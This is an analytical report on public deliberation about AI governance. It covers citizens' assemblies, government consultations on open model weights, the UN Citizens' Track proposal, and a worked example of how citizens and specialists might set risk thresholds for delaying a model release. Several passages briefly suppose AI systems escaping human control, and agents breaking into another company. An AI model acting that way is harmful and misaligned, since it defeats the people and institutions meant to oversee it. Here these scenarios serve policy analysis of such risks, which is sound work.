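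Nobody seems to have forbidden the subject. EPFL AI Center's list of speaker topics did not include it, and the participants then chose issues based partly on what they had heard. The theme they dropped on the third day might have been control, but the published account doesn't name it. The format may also have contributed to its absence, because participants had to address their proposals to Swiss society and politicians, and Switzerland can create a federal office more easily than it can restrain an AI company in California.

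Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Chappuis and Andrey, the two politicians who spoke on the assembly's first day, have since joined members of every group in the lower house in asking the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit, as Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA* reports. The government would rather emphasise innovation and trustworthy development. If the assembly had met after that appeal, with the same two guests, its list of issues might well have been different.

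The Belgian panel met less than a year after the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The panel mentioned nuclear weapons as a precedent for global agreements, but the agreements it wanted on AI concerned ethics, climate and social justice. It worried about losing control to foreign companies, which might decide which products Europeans can use. It wrote that "AI can exceed the capacity of humans", but as a reason to hope for faster medical and scientific research.

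The decision to leave out the technology probably mattered here. The argument that a powerful system might escape control starts from how developers train it, as in Soares's talk at Harvard. Someone who has seen AI only as 15 finished applications is unlikely to arrive at that argument alone. The panel seems to have noticed the gap, because it recommended that people learn to understand AI "as a system", including where the data comes from and how training works. The organisers had excluded much of that from the discussions.

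Even so, the members didn't treat AI's future as settled. One of them, Jonny, wrote a poem for the introduction that compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. He writes that "the genie is out of the bottle" and a world without AI is gone, but he ends by telling readers to make the right choices.

Neither assembly is evidence that informed citizens dismiss the risk of extinction. If participants had heard the arguments for and against taking that risk seriously, they might have dismissed it or made it their first concern. People can also believe a danger is real and still prefer to spend four days on something their own government can fix.

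### How the question limits the answer

The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held its first statewide citizens' assembly from April to June 2026. It discussed how digital progress and AI can support a self-determined life in old age, even for people who are ill or need care, a much narrower subject than those of the other two assemblies. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026) reports that the members proposed a chatbot as the central contact point where people could ask any question about long-term care and submit applications. They also wanted nursing homes to use robots widely to relieve their staff.

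Asking people how AI can help encourages them to list ways it can. A member could have said that old people mainly need more nurses, but that would have answered a different question, and a warning about superintelligence would have been out of place. The members did stretch the question by insisting that local contacts, such as neighbourhood nurses, should supplement the chatbot, and by calling for multigenerational housing and more community centres, which have little to do with AI.

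| | French-speaking Switzerland | Belgium | North Rhine-Westphalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 7,000 | 16,200 | 5,000 |
| Volunteers | 177 | 1,170 | 376 |
| Members | 40 | 60 | 78 |
| Days | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Subject | AI in society | AI in Europe over the next five years | AI and digital services in old age |
| Response arranged in advance | None | Feedback from Belgian and EU officials at a ceremony | Debate in the state parliament, then a committee |

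The assembly with the narrowest question had the most definite promise of a hearing, probably because a parliamentary committee can act on a proposal for a care chatbot, whereas it is hard to say which committee should receive a vision of AI in society. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* calls the Swiss report a "compass" for policymakers, which does not oblige them to reply. An open question can even lead to an assembly's cancellation. In February 2026 the canton of Geneva cancelled one on how to improve democracy, for which a thousand people had registered. A majority in the cantonal parliament complained that it lacked a "specific mandate", according to Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026).

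Organisers can also narrow a discussion without changing the official question. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, are unusually frank about doing this in their own citizen jury in Brussels. They asked residents how an AI system should share out electricity during a shortage. The system didn't exist, and nobody could answer the jurors' repeated questions about what data it would use and how it would decide.

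Early in the planning, the researchers instructed the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. They considered the question legitimate, but they needed answers they could use in a project about AI. One juror noticed and wrote in a questionnaire that the process was biased, above all because there was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

Pop Stefanija and Heyman analyse their jury with a theory developed for objects. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving without preventing it, while some cars can't be locked with the key inside. A jury's design can likewise encourage some contributions, discourage others and rule out a few. Theirs encouraged participants to draw on their own experience and discouraged any challenge to the premise. Because it aimed at consensus, it also gave less weight to disagreements that the researchers might have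 learned from.

The excluded question came up anyway in an exercise where jurors had to choose which of two imaginary households should get electricity. They argued about vulnerability and fairness, and the researchers concluded from the discussion that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for AI to resolve. But the final product was a list of seven principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and the researchers admit that it looked much like the lists that expert committees write without consulting the public.

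The jury was also small by then. Of the 20 people selected, 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the last.

### Do experts steer the participants?

Critics of citizens' assemblies often say that experts lead the participants to the conclusions the organisers wanted. People who know little about a subject have to rely on whoever explains it, and they can't easily tell what the explanation leaves out.

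The Swiss assembly is a good example for such a critic. EPFL's AI Center initiated it, helped pay for it and supplied the main speaker, who talked about Swiss AI projects among other things. One of the assembly's proposals is for politicians to provide lasting funding for AI research, and it lists EPFL first among the possible recipients. It also mentions Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped develop.

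There is an innocent explanation. Most survey respondents trusted universities with AI before the assembly began, and EPFL is probably the first research institute that people in French-speaking Switzerland think of. The participants also rated EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people can judge only the bias they notice. A speaker who is fair about everything he mentions can get high marks even if he leaves out the strongest argument against his own field. An outsider who opposed the funding would therefore have some reason to distrust the recommendation, even if the participants were sincere.

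Microsoft had a seat on the Belgian panel's oversight committee and two employees among the listed speakers and advisers, which a critic could question. The company doesn't seem to have gained much from this, since the panel called for curbs on monopolies and for European competitors. The other speakers and advisers came mostly from universities, hospitals, public bodies and technology firms. None of the listed organisations specialises in catastrophic risks from AI, and a panel can disagree with its speakers only on subjects that come up.

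One of the usual safeguards is to have an outside organisation run the sessions, as Demoscan did in Switzerland, so that the sponsor isn't in the room directing the discussion. But the sponsor still instructs that organisation. In Brussels, professional facilitators led the jury, and they discouraged the awkward question because the researchers had told them to.

Organisers can also invite experts who disagree. The Brussels jury heard only a computer scientist and a legal scholar. People from energy-sharing schemes, in which neighbours share electricity, could have spoken from experience. The researchers didn't include them, partly for practical reasons and partly, they concede, because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

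Outside observers can check the process. North Rhine-Westphalia had researchers monitor whether its assembly met quality standards. Monitors can tell whether a facilitator cut people off or a briefing was one-sided, though they may have little to say about a question that was too narrow from the start.

Control over the final text also protects participants. Swiss participants corrected their proposals on a large screen, so nobody could quietly soften a sentence afterwards. Publishing objections, as the Belgians did, is useful too, because a unanimous text from 60 strangers would look suspicious.

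Belgium's organisers gave citizens the most control by letting them choose the themes and having the speakers respond. This reduces steering by experts, but it makes the choice of themes depend on what citizens already know or have just seen. On the economy, the panel admitted that it had not reached a fully developed view and proposed a separate panel. Its members could do this because they knew they lacked information, but they couldn't ask for a session on a danger they had never heard explained.

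An organiser who adds a session on extinction is also setting the agenda, and some participants might reasonably wonder why she added it. Before the participants settle on their issues, she could reduce this problem by asking several outsiders with opposing views to say briefly what the programme has missed. A safety researcher might bring up loss of control, a sceptic might reply that it is science fiction, and a trade unionist might say that both were ignoring the people who label training data for low pay. The participants could then call back anyone they wanted to question further. They might still prefer to spend their time on deepfakes and copyright, but they would at least have made that choice themselves.

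## Government consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia

Governments usually ask the public about AI by publishing a document, setting a deadline and reading the responses, which is cheaper than holding an assembly. Anyone can answer an open consultation, so the respondents select themselves, whereas assemblies choose their members by lottery.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how the governments of the United States, Australia and Colombia consulted on AI. They chose these countries partly because all three published the comments they received. They conclude that policymakers in all three were not really listening. That seems a fair judgment of Colombia, but too harsh on the other two.

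### Three calls for comment

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the American president on technology, asked for views on AI models with "open weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer can't withdraw them. The notice, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), gave people 30 days to reply.

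In June 2023, Australia's industry department published a discussion paper that asked more broadly how the government should deal with the risks of AI. The department invited written submissions and held an online town hall with 345 participants and 11 roundtables with 204. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used algorithms to claim back welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

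Colombia's science ministry, Minciencias, asked for comments on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. People had just over a week to fill in an online form.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 26 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Written replies | 326 | 510 (447 public) | 73 |
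| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms and business associations | 39 (12%) | 136 (30%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and research groups | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profits | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Government and others | 4 (1%) | 19 (4%) | 9 (12%) |
| Government's response | July 2024 | January 2024 | 12 February 2024 |

The Australian percentages are based on the 447 public submissions. The Colombian column isn't quite comparable with the others, because respondents stated on the form which sector they represented. A professor writing on her own behalf would probably count as an individual in the American column and as a university in the Colombian one.

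Who replied to the consultations matters more than what share of the population did. Aaronson and Moreno stress that the share was far less than 1% in each country, but this is a poor measure. The September 2026 polls reached an even smaller share of Americans than Australia's consultation did of Australians, and they are still better evidence of public opinion.

### The criteria, applied to the United States

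Aaronson and Moreno ask five questions about each consultation: how and when the government approached people, what material it gave them, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They also place each country on a scale from IAP2, an international association for people who organise public participation. At the lowest level, a government informs people. Above that, it may consult them, involve them throughout the process, collaborate with them on each part of the decision, or empower them by doing what they decide.

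President Biden ordered the American consultation in October 2023, and the NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, announced it in a speech in December. After the official notice appeared, people could comment online, by post or by phone.

The material was less helpful. The notice explained the key terms but then asked 52 questions. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson 2025), an earlier study of this consultation alone, found that most respondents concentrated on one or two questions and that some seemed confused. A few sent in tweets or artwork. The software company Databricks was one of the few to answer every question.

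As far as Aaronson could tell, the NTIA did little to reach a broad public. Davidson promoted the consultation at two Washington policy organisations, the second time only six days before the deadline. Aaronson found no evidence of partnerships with other groups, though she grants there may have been some.

She says that most respondents had a direct stake in the subject, and gives computer scientists, engineers, artists and teachers as examples. This is a loose definition of a stake, and it makes the 241 individuals sound more like insiders than they probably were, though nobody can be sure because a third of them were anonymous.

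Aaronson says the NTIA's final report gave no details of the public response, and she compares the process to talking to a brick wall. When she tried to ask the agency about it, staff cancelled the meeting.

But NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) says that its findings are based "in large part on this feedback". The endnotes support this and suggest that agency staff read the cited comments closely. The report assesses "marginal risk", meaning the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. One endnote quotes 17 commenters to show that commenters generally agreed with this approach. Another gives commenters' estimates of how far open models were behind closed ones, along with Meta's objection that nobody can give a general figure.

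However, all 17 of those comments came from companies, associations, advocacy groups or teams of researchers. If that endnote is typical, the NTIA engaged with organisations but said almost nothing about the individuals who sent three-quarters of the comments, so Aaronson's complaint is fair in their case.

Aaronson and Moreno add two steps to the IAP2 scale after "consult". They credit all three governments with "acknowledging" comments but not with being "responsive", because none really used the comments to change policy. This is the wrong test, because a government that changed its policy whenever commenters asked would be handing the decision to whoever chose to comment. It is more reasonable to expect officials to say what they heard, what they accepted and why they rejected the rest. IAP2's own core values similarly require that participants learn how their input affected the decision.

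In the United States, agencies have had to invite comments on proposed rules since 1946, and courts expect them to answer the significant ones. But the NTIA had no such duty, because it was preparing a report for the president rather than a rule.

Australia did better by this standard. Its response set out what people had said and what the government would do about it, and referred to submissions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and one anonymous individual. *Staying AI safe*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, agrees that the response addressed several key points from the submissions.

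### Not hearing, not understanding, not getting an answer

A consultation can fail because people never hear of it, because they lack the background to answer, or because officials don't respond. Better communication by experts would help much more with the first two problems than with the third.

Colombians had little chance of hearing about their government's consultation. The ministry's post about it on X appeared five days before the deadline. The ministry had finished its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find.

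Researchers with a large audience could easily have told more people. If Coxon's resignation post had linked to an open consultation, for example, it would have given his readers a single, specific action, the kind that fear appeals promote best. But a researcher's followers tend to share his worries, so he would bring in more replies without making them more representative. The subject of a consultation also affects how many people reply. An earlier one by the same agency, on how to hold AI developers to account, drew over 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*.

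Of the consultations' failures, lack of background is the one experts are best placed to fix. The Australian paper assumed that readers already knew something about AI governance and risk, and many respondents in all three countries skipped questions. Aaronson and Moreno recommend short explainers and videos. Whoever writes these also chooses their framing, so they would need outside vetting like that which Stanford arranges for its polls. Experts could also help officials write questions that citizens can answer. Few citizens can estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, but many could say whether the benefit of an open model to small companies and researchers is worth the risk that a criminal uses it.

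Even well-informed people may not respond to a consultation. Aaronson cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that citizens spend their limited time on the few issues they care about deeply. They have even less reason to respond if they expect nobody to listen. In an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

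Such expectations can also make the comments worse. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson explained why he had not proposed special AI insurance and liability rules when the White House asked for input. He expected officials to reduce whatever he wrote to a yes or no on whether there was a problem, so he told them "no".

Experts can't repair this third failure by communicating better with the public, because only officials can answer the comments. In Colombia the consultation closed on a Tuesday and the ministry launched the final roadmap the following Monday. That left three full working days, enough to read the 73 replies but hardly enough to rethink a national roadmap. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but the final version had the same structure and content as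 the draft, with no changes marked.

### Consultation as a way to collect information

A defender of open consultations could say that Aaronson and Moreno expect the wrong thing of them. Officials hold consultations to learn what they don't know, and the people who can tell them are mostly those with an interest in the subject. Biden's order told the NTIA to consult "the private sector, academia, civil society, and other stakeholders", and did not mention a cross-section of the public.

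A good defence of the American consultation is that it gave officials specialist information. A health security centre at Johns Hopkins University told the NTIA about Evo, a biology model with open weights. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. A random sample of Americans would have been very unlikely to know this. One such comment can be more useful to an official than hundreds of opinions, even though its author volunteered.

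But officials who rely on this defence can't also claim that the replies represent public opinion. Aaronson found that most respondents supported open models, but in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that she cites, 23% wanted developers to open-source powerful models, 47% were opposed and 30% didn't know. The poll question mentioned biological weapons, which may have increased the opposition, but it also gave the case for openness. Anyone who had treated the comments as votes would probably have wrongly concluded that the public favoured open models.

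The NTIA didn't claim to speak for the public, but the Australian and Colombian governments came closer to doing so. Husic, the Australian minister responsible, said in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* that the consultation had made clear that "Australians want stronger protections". The 510 submissions were self-selected, so they can't show this, though it may well be true. Minciencias claimed in its final roadmap that its 73 respondents were very diverse and adequately represented opinion. By its own figures, about two-thirds of them had at least a master's degree, three-quarters were men, and one person had stopped at secondary school. The ministry had also consulted 16 named experts separately, so the citizens' consultation mostly gave it more of the same kind of advice.

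The defence also assumes that the people with useful information will respond. Companies employ staff to watch for consultations, but someone whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly cut probably doesn't know that one is open. She could tell officials how the system fails in practice, which its developer may not know or may prefer not to say. So even a government that wants only information has a reason to find people like her.

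### Did the policies change?

The United States had no restrictions on open weights, and the NTIA recommended none for the time being. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. Most commenters wanted roughly the same, but their comments may not have led to the recommendation. Davidson had already said when he announced the consultation that the review should "maximize the value of open source AI tools while minimizing the harms". In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on a new AI Action Plan. Respondents generally wanted the plan to put risk management and human rights first, according to GovTech's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*.

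In Colombia, the roadmap's influence on later policy is easier to see than the comments' influence on the roadmap. According to a summary by Universidad Externado de Colombia (2025), the national AI policy, CONPES 4144, draws on the roadmap's call for effective governance structures. But the digital rights group Fundación Karisma complained that civil society organisations had less than a working week to comment on a draft of that policy. The group had also attended a consultation session in May 2024, but found it too narrow for raising its main concerns.

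Australia's government went furthest towards acting on the submissions. Respondents broadly agreed that it should do more but differed widely on how, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, and this left ministers plenty of choice. In January 2024 the government promised a voluntary safety standard, work on labelling AI-generated material, and an expert group to develop options for mandatory guardrails, as The Medical Republic reported. The expert group operated until September 2024, when the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails. The government's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* cites the consultations as evidence that existing regulation was "not fit for purpose".

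In early 2026, however, Australia still had no comprehensive AI law and relied on voluntary standards, according to BABL AI's *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI*. After the 2023 consultation, the government had promised only to "consider mandatory safeguards", according to a ministerial briefing released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026).

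## Proposals to give citizens a standing role in AI governance

Most of the forums, assemblies and consultations described so far happened once, and the organisers then decided whether to act on the answers. Several groups now want citizens to have a permanent place in AI governance, where someone in power has to hear them regularly and reply. These proposals are new, and by late 2026 none had both secure funding and a decision-maker who had promised to respond.

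### The Citizens' Track

In August 2025 the UN created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It also created a panel of 40 experts who report to the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the Dialogue to two days a year and excludes military AI. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

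The Citizens' Track is a campaign to connect ordinary people's deliberations to this meeting. Its website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists about 30 supporting organisations. One of them, Connected by Data, a British non-profit that wants communities to have a say over data and AI, is the interim secretariat. Tim Davies of Connected by Data and a co-author had called for something similar in Tech Policy Press in October 2025. They took the idea from climate summits, which had begun to experiment with direct input from citizens.

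Under the model in the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), local groups would hold community assemblies, global bodies would engage with the public, and "docking points" would link the two. A docking point is a fixed place in the official process for citizens' conclusions. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Davies asks for a chance to influence the agenda beforehand, slots at the main meeting, and a report afterwards on how governments used the input.

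Suppose the Dialogue's chairs wanted to know whether governments should be able to halt the training of a dangerous model. Community groups in 40 countries might discuss this over the winter. A global assembly chosen by lottery would then weigh the groups' reports and expert evidence, and present its conclusions at the Dialogue. The chairs would publish governments' responses to those conclusions.

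Work has begun at the local level. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. Connected by Data's *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (2026) describes a test of a community conversation, held for an hour in a village hall with about 30 Women's Institute members aged between 40 and 80. According to CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the campaign planned to write a toolkit in October 2026 that any group could use to run its own community assembly.

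The UN side is much less advanced. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write the summary, would have to respond. For the next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, they are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. The 2026 co-chairs list four areas of agreement in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and a citizens' track is not among them. Even professional campaigners had few opportunities to engage with governments directly, five coalitions of them complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

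A docking point would also connect citizens to a Dialogue that produces nothing binding. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the co-chairs' summary carries less political weight because governments don't negotiate it. The best opening for citizens may be the UN resolution's requirement that the 2027 co-chairs get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", taking account of what other groups contribute. These understandings will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy, at which the General Assembly may also reconsider whether to continue the Dialogue, where the campaign wants citizens to have a permanent role.

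Money is short for both citizen participation and the UN Dialogue itself. The University of Sheffield, the Swiss foreign ministry and two other organisations gave seed funding, but at the end of July 2026 the next steps had no dedicated budget, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026). Davies still hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue. Under the UN resolution, the Dialogue gets no new money and relies on existing resources and voluntary contributions. Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* describes the UN office that supports the Dialogue as heavily reliant on donors.

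The campaigners still have a good reason to press on. Davies (2026), in *Citizens' Track on AI Update*, quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which argues that public deliberation is easier to build into a new institution than to add later. After a few years the Dialogue's attendees will be used to its agenda and speaking order, and giving citizens time to speak would mean taking it from someone else.

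At a planning meeting described in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), some participants objected to the campaign's name because "citizen" can exclude immigrants and refugees. Algorithms can reject asylum claims as well as mortgage applications, so an assembly drawn only from registered voters would leave out some of the people most exposed to such decisions.

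### Five options for deliberating globally

The campaign grew partly out of a report on a global citizens' assembly on AI that Connected by Data published in September 2024. That report offered five designs, which organisers could combine:

- **A citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports.** Something like it took place in 2023, when a "People's Panel" followed Britain's AI Safety Summit for four days, questioned experts who had been there and wrote recommendations.
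- **An independent global assembly.** The nearest model is a climate assembly linked to the COP30 summit in Brazil, for which organisers chose 100 people by lottery and gave them more than 40 hours of learning.
- **Distributed dialogues**, in which local groups everywhere discuss the same questions. The Citizens' Track has taken up this design most fully.
- **A collective intelligence process**, in which software gathers and sorts the views of very large numbers of people.
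- **AI as a topic in other deliberations.** This is probably the cheapest, because somebody else has already paid for the event and may have promised to listen.

These were designs, so they came with no authority or money. A non-profit could convene any of them, but only a government, the UN or a company could promise to act on the result.

Davies's best example of influence is a distributed dialogue that Britain's Department for Education commissioned in 2025. Teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions of generative AI, and within six weeks the project had collected views from more than 1,000 students, who stressed their relationships with teachers. The department then changed its standards for AI in schools. The dialogue needed no docking point because the department that commissioned it also wrote the standards. The UN Dialogue has no rules of its own to change, so its chairs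 could offer much less even if they listened just as carefully.

The campaign has also collected more than 80 cases of public participation on AI, involving over 200,000 people, into a "case book". *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies and three colleagues, draws on it to argue that "the evidence is clear" that participation works for highly technical global issues. But the organisers had asked people to nominate "inspiring and good practice examples", so people can learn from the case book how to run a good process, but not how often such processes succeed.

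### The Irish recommendation

A joint committee of the Irish parliament has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics. The proposal is one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

The committee can't convene the assembly itself. Parliament has set up earlier assemblies by resolution, with public money and an undertaking that the government would respond to each recommendation. If parliament did the same for AI, the Irish assembly would have a stronger position than the Citizens' Track, because the body replying to it could change the law. Ireland also has the best-known example of an assembly that led to constitutional change. Its assembly on abortion recommended reform, a parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

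"AI policy and ethics" is a very broad subject, though. The assembly on abortion dealt with one article of the constitution, so everyone could see whether politicians had responded. If an assembly asked only for "ethical AI", politicians could easily agree with it and then ignore it.

### From deliberation to legitimacy

Davies and his colleagues say that AI governance will lack legitimacy unless the people it affects help to shape it. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

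1. Decisions about powerful AI impose risks on everyone.
2. People who bear serious risks from a decision should have a say in it.
3. A minipublic that has heard the evidence can judge those risks well on everyone's behalf.
4. Its judgment can bind or guide the people who decide.

If all four are true, a decision that takes such a judgment seriously is more legitimate than one that companies and officials make alone.

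**Risks to everyone.** Airlines and carmakers also impose risks on strangers, but the public doesn't get a say each time an airline adds a flight. AI is different only if the possible harm is very large and people can't avoid it. People can move away from an airport, but they couldn't move away from an AI system that had escaped human control. These conditions hold for the few AI governance decisions that could lead to catastrophe, such as whether to train a much more powerful model. They don't hold for how an Irish nursing home uses a chatbot, so this argument gives a farmer in Peru no claim to a say in that decision.

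**A say for those affected.** Citizens of a democracy already have a say when they vote, whereas nobody elects the members of a minipublic or can vote them out. Defenders can reply that AI rarely decides elections, because few voters treat it as a top issue. Most people also have no vote in the countries where the leading AI companies work. CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that few of the important decisions currently go through any democratic deliberation internationally.

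This shows that voting leaves a gap, but it doesn't show that a lottery would fill it. A global assembly of 100 people would give each person on Earth about one chance in 80 million of a seat, which is too small to count as a say. The case for a lottery therefore has to be that the members would reach roughly the conclusions that others would have reached if they had attended. If seats were allocated by population, India would have about 18 of the 100, the United States would have four, and Ireland would have one seat in about every fifteen assemblies. An American senator could reasonably doubt that four people can speak for American voters, especially as American companies would be among those most affected.

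Estlund's question to experts, "what makes you boss?", also applies to a minipublic. After three weekends of study, its members know more than their neighbours, but their authority has to come from something other than that knowledge. Ireland has a good solution, because its elected parliament decides to hold the assembly and can put the assembly's most important proposals to a national referendum.

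Participants in Meta's forum still knew fairly little about chatbots after a weekend, so people like them probably couldn't estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Many supporters of assemblies answer that groups with varied experience often judge better than a few similar experts. But *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that this advantage shrinks as problems become larger and more complex. A more convincing answer is that citizens can leave the estimate to specialists and judge how much risk would be acceptable.

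Organisers can also steer a minipublic, as the researchers in Brussels did. Opposing experts and outside vetting make this harder, as does repetition. If three assemblies with different sponsors reach similar conclusions, the sponsors are less likely to have produced them. Community assemblies need another safeguard because anyone can organise one. A company or campaign group could hold fifty among its supporters and send the UN only the results it liked. It would be wiser to use these assemblies as a source of concerns and questions, and to leave the final judgment to members chosen by lottery.

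Assemblies take months, and the Dialogue meets only once a year. If its chairs asked citizens a question in May 2027, they would get the answer in May 2028. By then the "superhuman AI researcher" that the AI Futures Project expects might already exist. The best reply to this objection is that assemblies should settle principles before decisions depend on them. A judgment about which model to delay may be out of date within months, but people's views on how much danger a company may impose on others probably change more slowly.

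An assembly also has no authority over companies or other states. The Dialogue's chairs would have to pass its conclusions to governments, which would have to write them into national law before they reached a company, and anyone along the way could drop them. An Irish assembly's conclusions would go through fewer steps, but Ireland's parliament couldn't stop a model from being trained in California or China. Supporters can rightly reply that treaties begin with governments that know what their own citizens will accept, but a government that wants to win the race for AI can ignore both the treaty and the assembly.

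Giving an assembly binding power would cause another problem, since citizens would have nobody to vote out if it made a terrible mistake. An advisory assembly whose proposals the government must answer is easier to defend, though governments can evade the proposals. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

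*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework that separates how much a decision relies on a democratic process from how good that process is. The Citizens' Track could organise excellent assemblies that have no influence on decisions, so its backers need to make progress on both quality and influence.

### Dividing the work between citizens and specialists

In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes that the public set the values and priorities and that experts turn them into workable policy. Rose used to run public forums at Meta and now works at IBM. His division of roles needs a little more detail for catastrophic risks, because an emergency leaves no time for deliberation.

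| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable, and who must prove what | Citizens' assembly, with parliament's approval | In advance |
| Estimate the risk and investigate technical failures | Independent specialists | Before release and after any incident |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits the assembly helped to set | Within hours or days |
| Judge whether officials kept to those limits | A new assembly | Afterwards |

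Specialists should investigate incidents because the work requires secrecy as well as skill. For example, someone investigating how agents broke into another company has to read the details of the attack, and a leak could help others repeat it. Citizens don't need those details to decide that officials may suspend a model for 30 days but must publish their reasons.

A company might want to release a stronger model when a regulator could make it wait six months while researchers improve the safeguards. How much catastrophic risk would justify the delay?

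Suppose that releasing the model now has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that would kill *D* people, and that a six-month delay would remove a share *r* of that risk. The delay would then save *p* × *r* × *D* lives on average. But *B* people would die because medicines that the model would help discover would arrive later. If every life counts the same, the delay is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *B*/(*r* × *D*).

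Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that waiting would halve the risk, and that the delay would cause 20,000 deaths. The regulator should then order the delay if the chance of catastrophe is above 20,000/(0.5 × 10,000,000), or 0.4%.

All of these quantities are matters for specialists, but expertise in machine learning can't settle whether every life should count the same. An assembly might decide that deaths in a catastrophe should weigh more, perhaps because a catastrophe could also destroy hospitals and governments, or because the victims never agreed to the risk and may not have shared in the benefits. If the assembly gave those deaths ten times the weight, the threshold would fall to 1 in 2,500. Other members might object that patients who are dying now didn't agree to wait either.

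The specialists will probably disagree. Suppose one team puts the risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which is above the original threshold of 1 in 250, so the regulator should delay. But forecasters often prefer the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 1 in 1,000. That is below the threshold, so the regulator should allow release. The decision would therefore depend on which average the regulator uses, which looks like a statistical detail. With the assembly's lower threshold of 1 in 2,500, the regulator should delay under either average.

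Citizens could therefore set the risk threshold and also decide who carries the burden of proof. For instance, they could require a delay unless two independent teams both put the risk below the threshold. That decision depends on whether they fear an unnecessary delay more than going ahead when the risk is too high, and a group of ordinary people is well suited to answer that question.

The calculation changes if the catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people. Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths. Another six months would be worth 20,000 lives if it removed more than 2.5% of the remaining risk. Since the same might be true after each delay, a rule meant to allow one delay could become a permanent halt. An assembly would have to acknowledge this and say what evidence would end the waiting. It would also have to consider whether extinction is worse than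 the number of deaths suggests, because it would prevent all future generations from existing.

The roles of specialists and citizens are never completely separate, because specialists choose which dangers to estimate. A team that never considers loss of control will report no risk from it. A company that makes its own estimates can meet almost any threshold by being optimistic. Citizens would need the power to ask for a second opinion, and the specialists would need access to the model. Most importantly, the example assumes a regulator who can order a delay. The UN Dialogue has no such power, so for now a company or a national government would have to adopt the assembly's rule.

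### Using AI to extend deliberation

Some researchers think AI could narrow the gap between the few hundred people who can deliberate together and the billions who can't. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that conventional deliberation forces a choice between meaningful discussion for a few and superficial participation for many. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, partly because facilitators, venues and payments cost so much.

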